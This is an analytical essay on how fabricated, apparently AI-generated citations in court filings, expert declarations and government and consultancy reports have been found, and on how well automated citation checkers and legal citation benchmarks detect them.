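Law professor Eugene Volokh at first thought lawyers had no general obligation to look for hallucinations in an opponent's brief. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, he explains that a lawyer will naturally read any case critical to the opponent's argument, but many citations support minor points nobody disputes. Software can check a whole brief at once, but a lawyer still has to review the possible errors it flags, rule out typing mistakes and write up the rest, all at the client's expense.

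A rough calculation supports him. Checking a 20-citation brief by hand costs about $1,000, so if one brief in 50 contains a false citation, clients collectively pay $50,000 for each such brief found. A tool that cut the work to 15 minutes, or $75, per brief would lower that to $3,750, assuming it missed nothing. The one-in-50 rate is a guess, and the true rate surely varies with who wrote the brief.

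Finding false citations in an opponent's filing can help win the case and recover legal fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case, probably *Flycatcher*, in which the judge ended the case by ruling against the offending side and later awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* recommends checking partly as a way to recover costs. But a fee award generally covers only work on a brief that turned out to contain false citations, so clients whose lawyers check a brief and find nothing wrong pay for the check themselves.

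Volokh now advises lawyers who have Westlaw to run its document analyser on their opponents' filings as well as their own. He changed his mind because of how judges were reacting, particularly in *Landberg*, *Nuvola*, *Billups* and *Elizondo*. He doubts a court would sanction a lawyer for missing an opponent's hallucinations, but thinks the oversight may well annoy the judge.

His original argument about cost still stands, because the client pays for the check and part of the benefit is the lawyer's standing with the judge. Clients share that benefit if an irritated judge becomes less receptive to their case, though this is hard to measure. Cheap software narrows the disagreement, since few clients would object to paying for a quarter of an hour. The dispute is over paying for a lawyer to read every case.

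Some lawyers go further than Volokh. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, uses the Sullivan & Cromwell episode to argue that a lawyer can no longer assume an opponent's authorities exist. LawNext points out that reading an opponent's authorities was good practice long before AI, because a real case might not support the argument or a quotation might be out of context. On this view, a check has value even if it finds no fabrications, and the calculation above does not include that value.

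Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, accepts in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that judges now expect more of lawyers. But he objects to punishing those whose own filings are accurate, which he calls a slippery slope. The profession's rules seem to support him. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no duty to investigate everything an opponent files.

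The harshest consequence so far fell on a client, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, in a California dispute over a pet dog. He lost the chance to object to two fake cases in the trial court's ruling because his lawyer had not challenged them. The lawyer had also copied both cases into the order she drafted for the judge, so the dispute is weak support for punishing a lawyer who only fails to check citations.

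Liu and colleagues observe that when the person filing does not verify citations, the task passes to opponents, clerks and judges. They cite several courts that consider these groups badly placed to do it. Of the three, the opponent can at least raise the problem before the hearing, which is a reason to want opponents to check citations even if doing so is inefficient for each client. However, a rule that everyone must check the other side's citations would be hardest on people without a lawyer, who usually have no subscription to a commercial legal database.

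### Expert witnesses

An expert's declaration resembles a consultant's report more than a brief does, because it mostly cites studies and the lawyers who receive it seldom know the field. In two well-known cases, opposing lawyers still found the false references in such declarations by looking them up.

*Kohls v. Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, to influence elections. The state hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, to explain in a declaration why deepfakes are dangerous. In November 2024 the lawyers challenging the law told the court that one of the studies he cited did not exist. The journal was real, but the pages he cited contained other articles. Volokh then noticed a second reference he could not find.

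Hancock admitted that he had used GPT-4o when drafting the declaration, and that it cited two non-existent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. He thought the model had filled in places where he had written "[cite]" as a reminder to himself. The state's lawyers said they had not known about the AI use or the errors. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

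The state lost all of Hancock's evidence because of three references, although he stood by his opinions and real research supported much of what he said. Provinzino accepted that the mistakes were unintentional but wrote that they had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court.

The error in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* was smaller and harder to recognise. Music publishers had sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration about how many of Claude's conversations the two sides should sample. She cited a real article in a statistics journal, but when Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format the reference, it kept the correct link and gave the wrong title and authors.

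Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer for the publishers, contacted the journal and one of the supposed authors, then told the judge at a hearing in May 2025 that there was no such article. He was right that the reference was false, but there was a real article behind it. The link led to that article, although searching for the title or authors found nothing.

Judge Susan van Keulen called the episode a serious concern, but less serious than relying on invented material without verifying it, as MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* explains. She struck out one paragraph of the declaration and said the error made the rest less credible.

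The publishers had good reason to examine Chen's footnotes because the sample size affected how much evidence Anthropic would have to hand over. Few readers of an ordinary consultancy report would ask a journal whether a cited article exists.

### When the judge's own order is wrong

Demir notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders. Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation and released their letters that October.

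Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. About three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to him, pointing out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. Within two days, the state's lawyers told him that his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced the order and at first described the mistakes as clerical.

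In both cases the losing side raised the errors. It had the strongest reason to check the ruling line by line, since pointing out a false quotation might get the decision reversed, while the winners had reason to leave the ruling alone. Lawyers may also hesitate to tell a judge that a ruling contains fabrications when that judge will decide the rest of their case. RumbergerKirk's *Should Lawyers Now Fact-Check Judges?* warns that a well-phrased false citation can get past a diligent reader.

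Neals told Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his office's policy. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual review. If so, the errors got through because nobody carried out that review, not because a reviewer missed them. The only public evidence for this is the judges' own accounts, just as Deloitte's account is the only public evidence of how its errors arose.

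Afterwards, Neals replaced his spoken rule about AI with a written one. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case and attach it. Wingate's changes look more useful than a written rule, because lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell and Butler Snow ignored the written AI policies their firms already had. Staff will discover that a case does not exist when they try to print it, but someone still has to read the printout to catch a false quotation.

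## How cited scholars, reporters and scanning companies find errors in reports

A consultant's report has no opponent to check it, so its errors come out only if someone the client hasn't paid decides to look at the footnotes. So far these people have included an academic who recognised a false title, reporters, lawyers suing over a government policy, and a company that sells citation-checking software. Their knowledge and motives differ, which affects which reports they choose and which errors they find.

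### A book its supposed author never wrote

Chris Rudge spotted a false book in Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare compliance system because he knew the supposed author's work. Lisa Burton Crawford is his colleague at the University of Sydney, and the title did not fit her work on public and constitutional law. Rudge told the Associated Press he knew instantly that either AI had invented the book or it was the world's best-kept secret. He went on to find up to 20 errors. A misquoted judgment troubled him more than the book, because Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that would rely on its report.

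Rudge was suspicious of the title immediately because he was already reading a report in his own field. Crawford could confirm his suspicion just by saying that she had not written the book.

Language models make it more common for a report to cite false work by someone who can recognize the error, because the surnames in their false references tend to belong to the field's best-known scholars. These scholars are also among the people most likely to read a new report on the subject or hear about it from a colleague.

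Suppose a report contains four fabricated references, each naming three real scholars, and anyone in the field has a 1% chance of reading the relevant page. The chance that at least one of the 12 named scholars sees the reference is about 11%. If each has ten colleagues who know their work well enough to be suspicious, 132 people could spot a fabrication, and the chance rises to about 73%. The 1% is a guess, and colleagues tend to read the same things, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, colleagues far outnumber the named scholars, so it is not surprising that Rudge noticed the book before Crawford did.

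If a false reference names only an institution, there is no named author to recognise it as false. An employee of McKinsey or the World Bank cannot remember everything the organisation has published, and may assume that another department wrote the report. A scholar who sees their own real article in a bibliography also has no reason to be suspicious unless they read the sentence it is cited to support.

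### Reporters who look up the references

Most reporters do not know a field well enough to recognise a false title, so they have to look up the references and contact the people named in them. This takes longer but works for any subject. They also need a story that readers will care about, so they tend to choose documents already in the news.

One such document was the 2025 report of the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission. President Trump had set up the commission under his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to examine chronic disease in children. The White House published the report on 22 May, and on 29 May NOTUS, a Washington news site, revealed that it cited studies that did not exist. Smith and Intagliata (2025), in *The Trump administration's report on kids' health cites made-up scientific studies*, name Margaret Manto as one of the reporters who revealed this and mention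 that the report also misinterpreted evidence. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as an author of one of the studies, told NOTUS that the paper was not real.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", and the government published a corrected version. Her explanation implies that each faulty entry has a real source, as did Deloitte's claim of poor transcription in Australia. A reporter can test that by asking the supposed author, as NOTUS did.

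The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two cases within three months. On 28 August 2025 its government released the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities that it had commissioned from a team led by two education professors. On 12 September the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the plan's references did not exist. One of them, for a 2008 film, also appears as a made-up example in a university's citation guide. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible citation errors and said it would correct them.

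The province's health department had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for the other report, a 526-page plan to deal with the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The report went online in May, and the *Independent*, a local news outlet, exposed its false references on 22 November, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). By then the Education Accord and Deloitte's Australian report had both made the news, which probably encouraged local reporters to look at what else the province had bought.

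One of the false papers listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher in Nova Scotia, and six other authors. She told the *Independent* that the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six. The people listed could have exposed the reference, but there is no sign that any of them complained publicly during those six months, and they may never have seen it in the 526-page report. Tomblin Murphy, like Keyes, helped identify the error mainly because a reporter asked her.

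Deloitte Canada told *Fortune* that it stood behind its recommendations and that the "small number of citation corrections" it was making did not affect the findings. It said that AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used" to support some citations. But the *Independent* found that Deloitte had drawn on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. If a figure or assumption in those analyses came from a paper that does not exist, Deloitte would have to find real evidence for it or redo the analysis, because deleting the citation would leave it without a source.

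The provincial government was slower to respond than Deloitte. Two days after the *Independent*'s story, the report was still on the government's website, and neither the premier's office nor the health department had publicly addressed the errors. The premier, Tony Wakeham, had taken office only a month earlier and the other main party had commissioned the report, so he could have criticised it with little political risk. Even the report's price became public through an outsider, a blogger who published the result of an access to information request.

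South Africa's government reacted more strongly. In April 2026 its communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft about two weeks later, after the news site News24 reported that some of the cited articles did not exist. A draft is easier to withdraw than a finished report because nobody has acted on it yet, but the withdrawal also spared the public from commenting on a policy whose evidence was in doubt. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five times that AI-generated text or citations in official or semi-official documents have embarrassed governments.

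### Lawyers who sue over a published policy

People harmed by a government policy can sometimes sue after it is published, so the policy can acquire paid opponents. The clearest example is the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which Congress gave $101 million in 2026. By law, about three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective.

On 23 June 2026 the US health department issued two notices inviting new grant applications. Recipients would have to promote "body literacy", which the department described as understanding how the body works when healthy. The notices also included the department's statement that girls who learn it are much more likely to remain abstinent. Three days after issuing them, the department ended nearly all existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and a Planned Parenthood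 affiliate lost money, and they sued on 14 July together with SIECUS, a sex education organisation.

The next day they filed the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026), with a declaration by Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, who had looked up the seven articles cited in the notices. Two did not exist. For three more, the named author had never published such an article in the named journal. The filing came at most 22 days after the notices were published.

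Looking up seven articles at ten minutes each takes little more than an hour, which is very little compared with the rest of the work on a federal lawsuit. Talmor also found real articles, published in other journals, with titles similar to the three misattributed ones. One studied sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that another reviewed family planning methods based on fertility awareness, and the department had cited it for the claim about abstinence. If the department had blamed formatting, as the White House did over the MAHA report, the plaintiffs could have replied that the real articles did not support its claims either.

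The government's lawyers, Pirro, Pfaffenroth and colleagues (2026), argued in *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* that the grant decisions were within the department's discretion, and that a full review would show the department had "considered the available evidence". Five days later, Torcello, Talmor and colleagues (2026) told the court in *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* that the government had not defended the nonexistent sources.

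Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August, eight weeks after the notices came out. His opinion, as quoted by Crosscheck, said the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is not a finding that the department had used AI. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from implementing the new policy until the case ends.

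The plaintiffs might have won this order without Talmor's check. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented some of the plaintiffs, quotes Cooper's objection that the department wanted to teach teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing unprotected sex and its alternatives. He concluded that the new policy, with its unexplained criteria, was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably justified. The false citations were only part of the case for that conclusion. K-12 Dive reports that Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, because he doubted his court had the power to. Georgetown Law lists September filings in which the two sides were still arguing over whether to set the money aside.

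Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. This is plausible because the department had noted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, and models fabricate more when a subject has little literature. But the notices cited only seven articles, and several of the other new teaching requirements had no citations, so there were few other places for false citations to appear.

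The case also suggests that publicity may not prevent further errors. The notices came out 13 months after NOTUS exposed the MAHA report, which had also come from a commission under Kennedy. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes a pattern at the department that includes a June 2025 report to Congress on Covid vaccines, which cited unpublished studies and misrepresented others. Different staff probably wrote these documents, so the pattern doesn't show that the same people ignored a warning. But if the department had started looking up the citations in everything it published, it should have caught the two invented articles.

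Lawsuits are unlikely to expose many errors in consultancy reports. Cooper could consider the footnotes because US law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions and because the plaintiffs had lost grants. Someone who loses a welfare payment after a ministry follows a consultant's advice would usually find it much harder to show that a false footnote caused the loss.

### A company that scans reports in bulk

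Rudge, the reporters and Talmor each started with a document that already interested them. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, searches many documents for bad ones. It also sells Hallucination Check, the tool it uses to find false citations, and ends its investigations by inviting readers to try it. The investigations are partly advertisements, and GPTZero gains most when it finds many false references in a famous firm's work.

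GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how the company checks public reports by major consulting firms. An automated search finds the reports, and Hallucination Check scans their references. An employee then verifies the results by hand, partly because a false accusation would damage GPTZero's reputation. The company publishes its findings one firm at a time.

The firms or their researchers published all the papers discussed below themselves, so these cases are weak evidence about commissioned work. Researchers in the field might never have noticed many of the errors, because the references often name companies and magazines instead of scholars.

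EY Canada's 44-page report from late 2025 on fraud in loyalty schemes listed its sources in a table with web addresses. GPTZero found that almost all the addresses were broken or fake, and that more than half of the titles did not match any real source. GPTZero's account includes no reply from EY and no independent check by a newspaper, but readers can confirm many of the broken addresses by trying them.

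EY's report cited a nonexistent McKinsey report on the loyalty economy. GPTZero found the identical reference in a post published six months earlier on a financial technology website. EY's staff or their AI tool had therefore probably copied the false reference, giving it the backing of a major accounting firm. GPTZero also found that the *Canberra Times* had referred to the EY report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated false claims from the report.

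The KPMG case concerned the firm's own 2025 paper on the benefits of AI. GPTZero lists it among its investigations, and the press reported it in June 2026. Moon (2026), *A report on the benefits of AI*, says in its headline that the paper was "reportedly" full of hallucinations and attributes the finding to an investigation. This is weaker evidence than confirmation by KPMG or a newspaper's own check.

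In the PwC Middle East case, fake references were a less serious problem than real sources that did not support the claims attached to them. A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined four reports that the firm published between 2024 and 2026, and found only four citations in total that met GPTZero's definition of a fake. In one unsupported claim, a report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million. The cited source gives 3.58 million, and 13 million is close to the number of electric cars sold there.

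GPTZero accuses PwC of inventing a product called Citizen Pulse. According to one PwC report, governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it, but none of the cited pages mentions it. GPTZero acknowledges that PwC Australia ran surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023, so the product may be a badly exaggerated version of something real. A web address in another of the reports is better evidence of AI use, because it contains a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. The tag doesn't show whether ChatGPT also wrote the surrounding text.

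The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) presents the finding as fact and describes the reports as a way to win consulting work. GPTZero goes further and says its investigations show a link between fake citations, high scores on its AI detector and unsupported claims. But its checker had already flagged these four reports as suspicious, so they cannot show how an unflagged report would have scored.

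### Accenture's reply

Accenture is the only firm in this group known to have disputed the cause of its errors. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged citations in three papers. It flagged 15 of 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agriculture that Accenture's African arm produced with IE University in Spain. It also flagged 7 of 102 and 9 of 54 in two research papers that Accenture employees posted online in 2026. Accenture had not officially published those two.

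GPTZero counts a citation as hallucinated if it matches no real source or combines details from several, so the total of 31 does not mean 31 invented studies. Some of GPTZero's examples are real publications with the wrong title, date or authors. Tech Times UK quotes a post that Toby Murray had written months earlier about similar accusations at an academic conference. He warned that ordinary tools such as Google Scholar also produce faulty references, so an error in a bibliography does not prove that anybody used a language model.

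The Financial Times examined parts of the agriculture paper and found factual errors and claims that the cited sources did not support. In one passage, Accenture and IE University wrote that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the cited study was about cocoa in Africa.

Accenture told the newspaper that it had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It promised to correct and republish the paper but declined to explain how it had reached this conclusion. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and would correct any errors they confirmed.

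Accenture could be right. A tired researcher can attribute a study to the wrong continent, and GPTZero admits that its tools cannot prove that a language model was responsible. But outsiders cannot judge Accenture's claim without an explanation, and the firm had an obvious reason to prefer that claim because it sells advice on using AI. Accenture needs to know the cause to decide what to fix, but the cause matters much less to a reader who wants to know about cocoa disease in Colombia, because the cited study does not answer that question either way.

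### How long the errors lasted

The table shows how long it took outsiders to find the errors, or to make them public where the date of discovery is unknown. It includes four court documents for comparison. Where only the month or year of publication is known, the delay is a range or a minimum.

| Document | Who found the errors | Days |
|---|---|---|
| **Court documents** | | |
| Judge Wingate's order, Mississippi | Lawyers for the losing side | 2 or fewer |
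| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | Opposing lawyers | 7 or fewer |
| Brief in *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers | 14 |
| Judge Neals's opinion, New Jersey | Lawyers for the losing side | About 21 |
| **Commissioned and official reports** | | |
| MAHA report | NOTUS reporters | 7 |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | News24 reporters | About 14 |
| Newfoundland's Education Accord | CBC reporters | 15 |
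| US health department's grant notices | Lawyers suing the department | 22 or fewer |
| Deloitte's Australian welfare report | Chris Rudge, a scholar in the field | 49 or fewer |
| Deloitte's Newfoundland health report | The *Independent*'s reporters | 175 to 205 |
| **Self-published papers** | | |
| KPMG on the benefits of AI | GPTZero | At least 160 |
| EY Canada on loyalty fraud | GPTZero | Less than a year |
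| Accenture and IE University on agriculture | GPTZero | About 300 or more |
| PwC Middle East, oldest of four reports | GPTZero | About 650 |

The median delay is about 10 days for the court documents and about 18 for the commissioned and official reports. The gap is surprisingly small, but these cases are not a random sample. Most of the reports whose errors were found quickly were controversial or came from a government that reporters already watched closely. Deloitte's Newfoundland report, a long technical document about staffing, is probably more typical of what consultancies sell, and its errors took the longest of the six to find.

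GPTZero set up its search of consultancy reports only in 2026, so it could not have found PwC's October 2024 paper within weeks. The long delays for the self-published papers therefore do not show that scanning is slow. A scanner working through an archive will find old errors first and should find new ones sooner after publication once it has caught up.

The table also leaves out undiscovered errors. If outsiders found six bad reports within a few weeks and never found another 94, the table would show the same delays as if only six had existed. Recent reports also make discovery look faster than it is, because a report published in November 2026 can appear in a table made that December only if somebody found the error within weeks. To compare the finders fairly, a researcher would have to choose reports at random on the day of publication, check all their references, and then wait to see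 which errors other people noticed.

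## How automated citation checkers work and what they miss

GPTZero uses software to find false references in published reports, and a report's producer could run similar software before delivery. These programs are fast, cheap, and fairly good at detecting sources that do not exist. It is harder for them to check whether a real source supports a claim, because they have to obtain the source and read it.

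### From a PDF to a verdict

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free citation checker for scientific papers. The program converts a PDF to text, finds the reference section and rejoins entries split by a line or page break. A small trained model then labels the parts of each entry, such as the authors, title and journal. The program compares each title, character by character, with the titles in its databases and accepts a match if they are at least 90% alike, so a 60-character title can differ from the real one by about six characters. It relies on titles because writers abbreviate names and journals in many ways. Checking a paper took 7 to 35 seconds on average, depending on the computer, and needed no internet connection, which is useful for confidential drafts.

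If the program misreads a title, a real source looks fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references and, after removing entries that were not academic references, found no match for 2.33% of references. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search cut this to 1.54%, so about a third of the unmatched references had probably been misread. Some checkers use a language model for extraction, and *Hallucination Detector* (2026) warns that this can make results vary between runs.

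Other checkers score several details together. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared each reference with records in three scholarly databases and gave it a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A score of 80 or more counts as a confirmed match and 65 to 79 as a probable one. Anything lower counts as hallucinated.

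Suppose a model changes one word of a ten-word title but gets the authors and year right. The titles share 9 of 11 distinct words, so the reference scores 89 and passes. A real title with the right year and entirely invented authors scores exactly 80 and also passes. A checker with these weights would miss many of the false author lists that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedical references.

These rules already rejected some real sources, and stricter ones would reject more. When Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references from each group, it judged all the confirmed ones real, along with 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those classed as hallucinated.

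A checker therefore needs to search further before labeling an unmatched reference false. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), automatic searches left 36% to 61% of model-written citations unresolved under nearly all the conditions tested. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 existed, but they couldn't settle the other 15. In its manual checks, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if no such work turns up or if the closest match differs from it in at least two key details.

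The last step is to read the source. *CiteAudit* (2026) divides this work into extracting the claim, retrieving the source, matching the two, reasoning about them and reaching a judgment. The table shows which of the five classes of false citation each step can catch.

| Step | What it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the reference and split it into fields | Nothing by itself | A misread title makes a real source look invented |
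| Look it up and score the match | Non-existent citations, mismatched names | Small changes to a real reference pass; real sources missing from the index fail |
| Search further for unmatched references | The same classes, with fewer false alarms | The search may end without an answer |
| Open the source and find the passage | Wrong pages, misquotations | The copy may lack page numbers or full text |
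| Compare the passage with the claim | Misrepresented content | The checker may misunderstand either one |

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test for legal citation checkers. It has 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them.

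They created non-existent citations by attaching random numbers to a made-up series of law reports, and mismatched ones by swapping in the name or number of another case. They also changed page references to point to an earlier page of the same decision. For other errors, they had a language model replace a word or two in a quotation or change what a case supposedly held. The other 300 excerpts are language models' statements of what real cases decided, and 258 of those are wrong.

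Some of these errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, since a made-up law report series stands out more than a plausible number in a real series. The misquotations may be harder to catch, because a single changed word is less noticeable than the invented sentences that have appeared in real filings.

The researchers ran five models on 390 of the excerpts, first with only the text and then as agents that chose their own next action. The agents could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, open decisions, and search within them.

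Recall is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As an agent, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives its precision:

precision = 0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.408

The paper reports the same precision, 40.8%, and calculates both precision and recall on flagged passages. About three in five of GPT-5's flags were therefore false alarms. Without search tools, its recall was only 58.2% but its precision was almost the same, at 36.9%, so the tools mainly helped it find more errors. The other four models did worse as agents, with recall between 41.1% and 66.9% and precision between 12.0% and 28.9%.

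The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code. Its precision was much higher, at 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%, giving an F1 of 68.8%. The table gives recall for each class of error.

| Error class | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
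| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The results for wrong pages are the least reliable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report that GPT-5's recall for wrong pages was 18.2% in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the same project. A wrong page number also does less harm than a misrepresented decision. For a client, the most worrying result in the table is probably that Opus 4.8 missed a third of the misrepresented content.

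GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. The average excerpt had about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 took more than four steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would take nearly 90 steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, and those excerpts accounted for more than a third of the errors it missed. It also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of excerpts. Long briefs would make these problems worse, and the longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

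The agents also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had left in the original briefs. One brief gave a case's volume number as 216 instead of 276.

### Why most flags are false alarms

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton test are false, a much higher share than in most real documents. As false citations become rarer, a checker finds fewer errors but continues to flag sound citations at about the same rate. If s is the share of citations that are false, r is recall and f is the share of sound citations that the checker flags, then:

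precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

The published figures give a rough estimate of f if each flag counts as one citation and the test results hold for the whole collection. GPT-5 would flag 934 of the 1,107 false citations. At 40.8% precision, it would also flag about 1,356 of the 3,392 sound ones, so f is about 40%. The same calculation gives about 6.4% for Opus 4.8. The table shows what each would flag in 1,000 citations.

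| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5: flags | GPT-5: real errors among them | Opus 4.8: flags | Opus 4.8: real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the test set) | 509 | 208 (41%) | 203 | 155 (76%) |
| 6.57% (briefs drafted by GPT-5.1) | 429 | 55 (13%) | 101 | 41 (41%) |
| 2% | 409 | 17 (4%) | 76 | 13 (17%) |
| 0.2% (Butler Snow's audited filings) | 401 | 2 (0.4%) | 65 | 1 (2%) |

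Somebody has to investigate every flag. If that takes ten minutes at $300 an hour, each flag costs $50. For 1,000 citations, 2% of them false, following up all of GPT-5's flags costs about $20,000, or $1,200 for each error found. Following up Opus 4.8's flags costs about $3,800, or $300 per error. Looking up all 1,000 citations by hand would cost $50,000, or $2,500 per error if it found all 20.

A checker can therefore save money even when five out of six of its flags are wrong, if people keep following them up. That may be difficult, because a junior lawyer who has just investigated 23 false alarms from GPT-5 has little reason to expect the next flag to be correct.

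*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found a similar problem when it compared 13 checkers on 2,526 academic references. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the sound references. If 2% of references were false, one in every six to ten flags from the best checkers would be a real error, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the worst. The test covers only details such as titles and authors, not whether a source supports a claim.

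Giving a model more tools made some of these results worse. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a lookup program, it caught 99% of the false references but also flagged 43% of the sound ones, more than three times the rate without the tool. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

The checker worked much better when the lookup program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6. This arrangement also caught 99% of the false references, but it flagged only 3.7% of the sound ones. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit on performance because they developed the lookup program alongside the test. Even with this accuracy, if 2% of references were false, the checker would raise nearly two false alarms for each real error it caught.

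Buyers should therefore be wary of a vendor who advertises only recall. As *Hallucination Detector* points out, a test containing only false citations cannot measure precision. A program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score on such a test, and some of the small models in the HALLMARK test flagged more than 95% of the references.

### Sources that the tools cannot open

Many false alarms occur because the database lacks a real source. Liu and colleagues found that CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs they collected, about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The test included 132 sound citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%.

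GPT-5 did better than Gemini partly because it looked for evidence elsewhere. For example, it confirmed that a 2006 decision existed by finding another court document that cited it. This is sensible but can fail, because false references get copied too. Another website had already mentioned the nonexistent McKinsey report that EY Canada cited, so a checker that accepted that mention as proof would have passed the citation.

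Even when a free database has the decision, it may lack the usable text or page numbers a checker needs. This was true of 19.9% of the decisions the agents retrieved. Commercial databases often have both, but some charge up to $100 per query. People without a subscription face the same obstacle. CanLII, a free database, covers courts throughout Canada, but according to the Princeton researchers' blog post, it bars automated agents.

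Consultancy reports are also hard to check because some of the articles they cite may be behind paywalls, where a checker can use a scholarly index to confirm that an article exists but can't read it. The reports also cite web pages, government documents and other consultancies' work, which scholarly indexes often leave out. HalluCiteChecker's default databases mainly cover computing and the sciences, so the tool would probably flag most of the references in Deloitte's Australian welfare report, including the sound ones.

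Producers have an advantage over outsiders here because whoever cites a source should already have a copy. A firm could require its staff to attach copies of their sources, as Judge Wingate's staff now do, and give the checker those copies.

### Why a second model is not an independent reviewer

Some producers may ask one model to check another's work, but language models often make the same errors.

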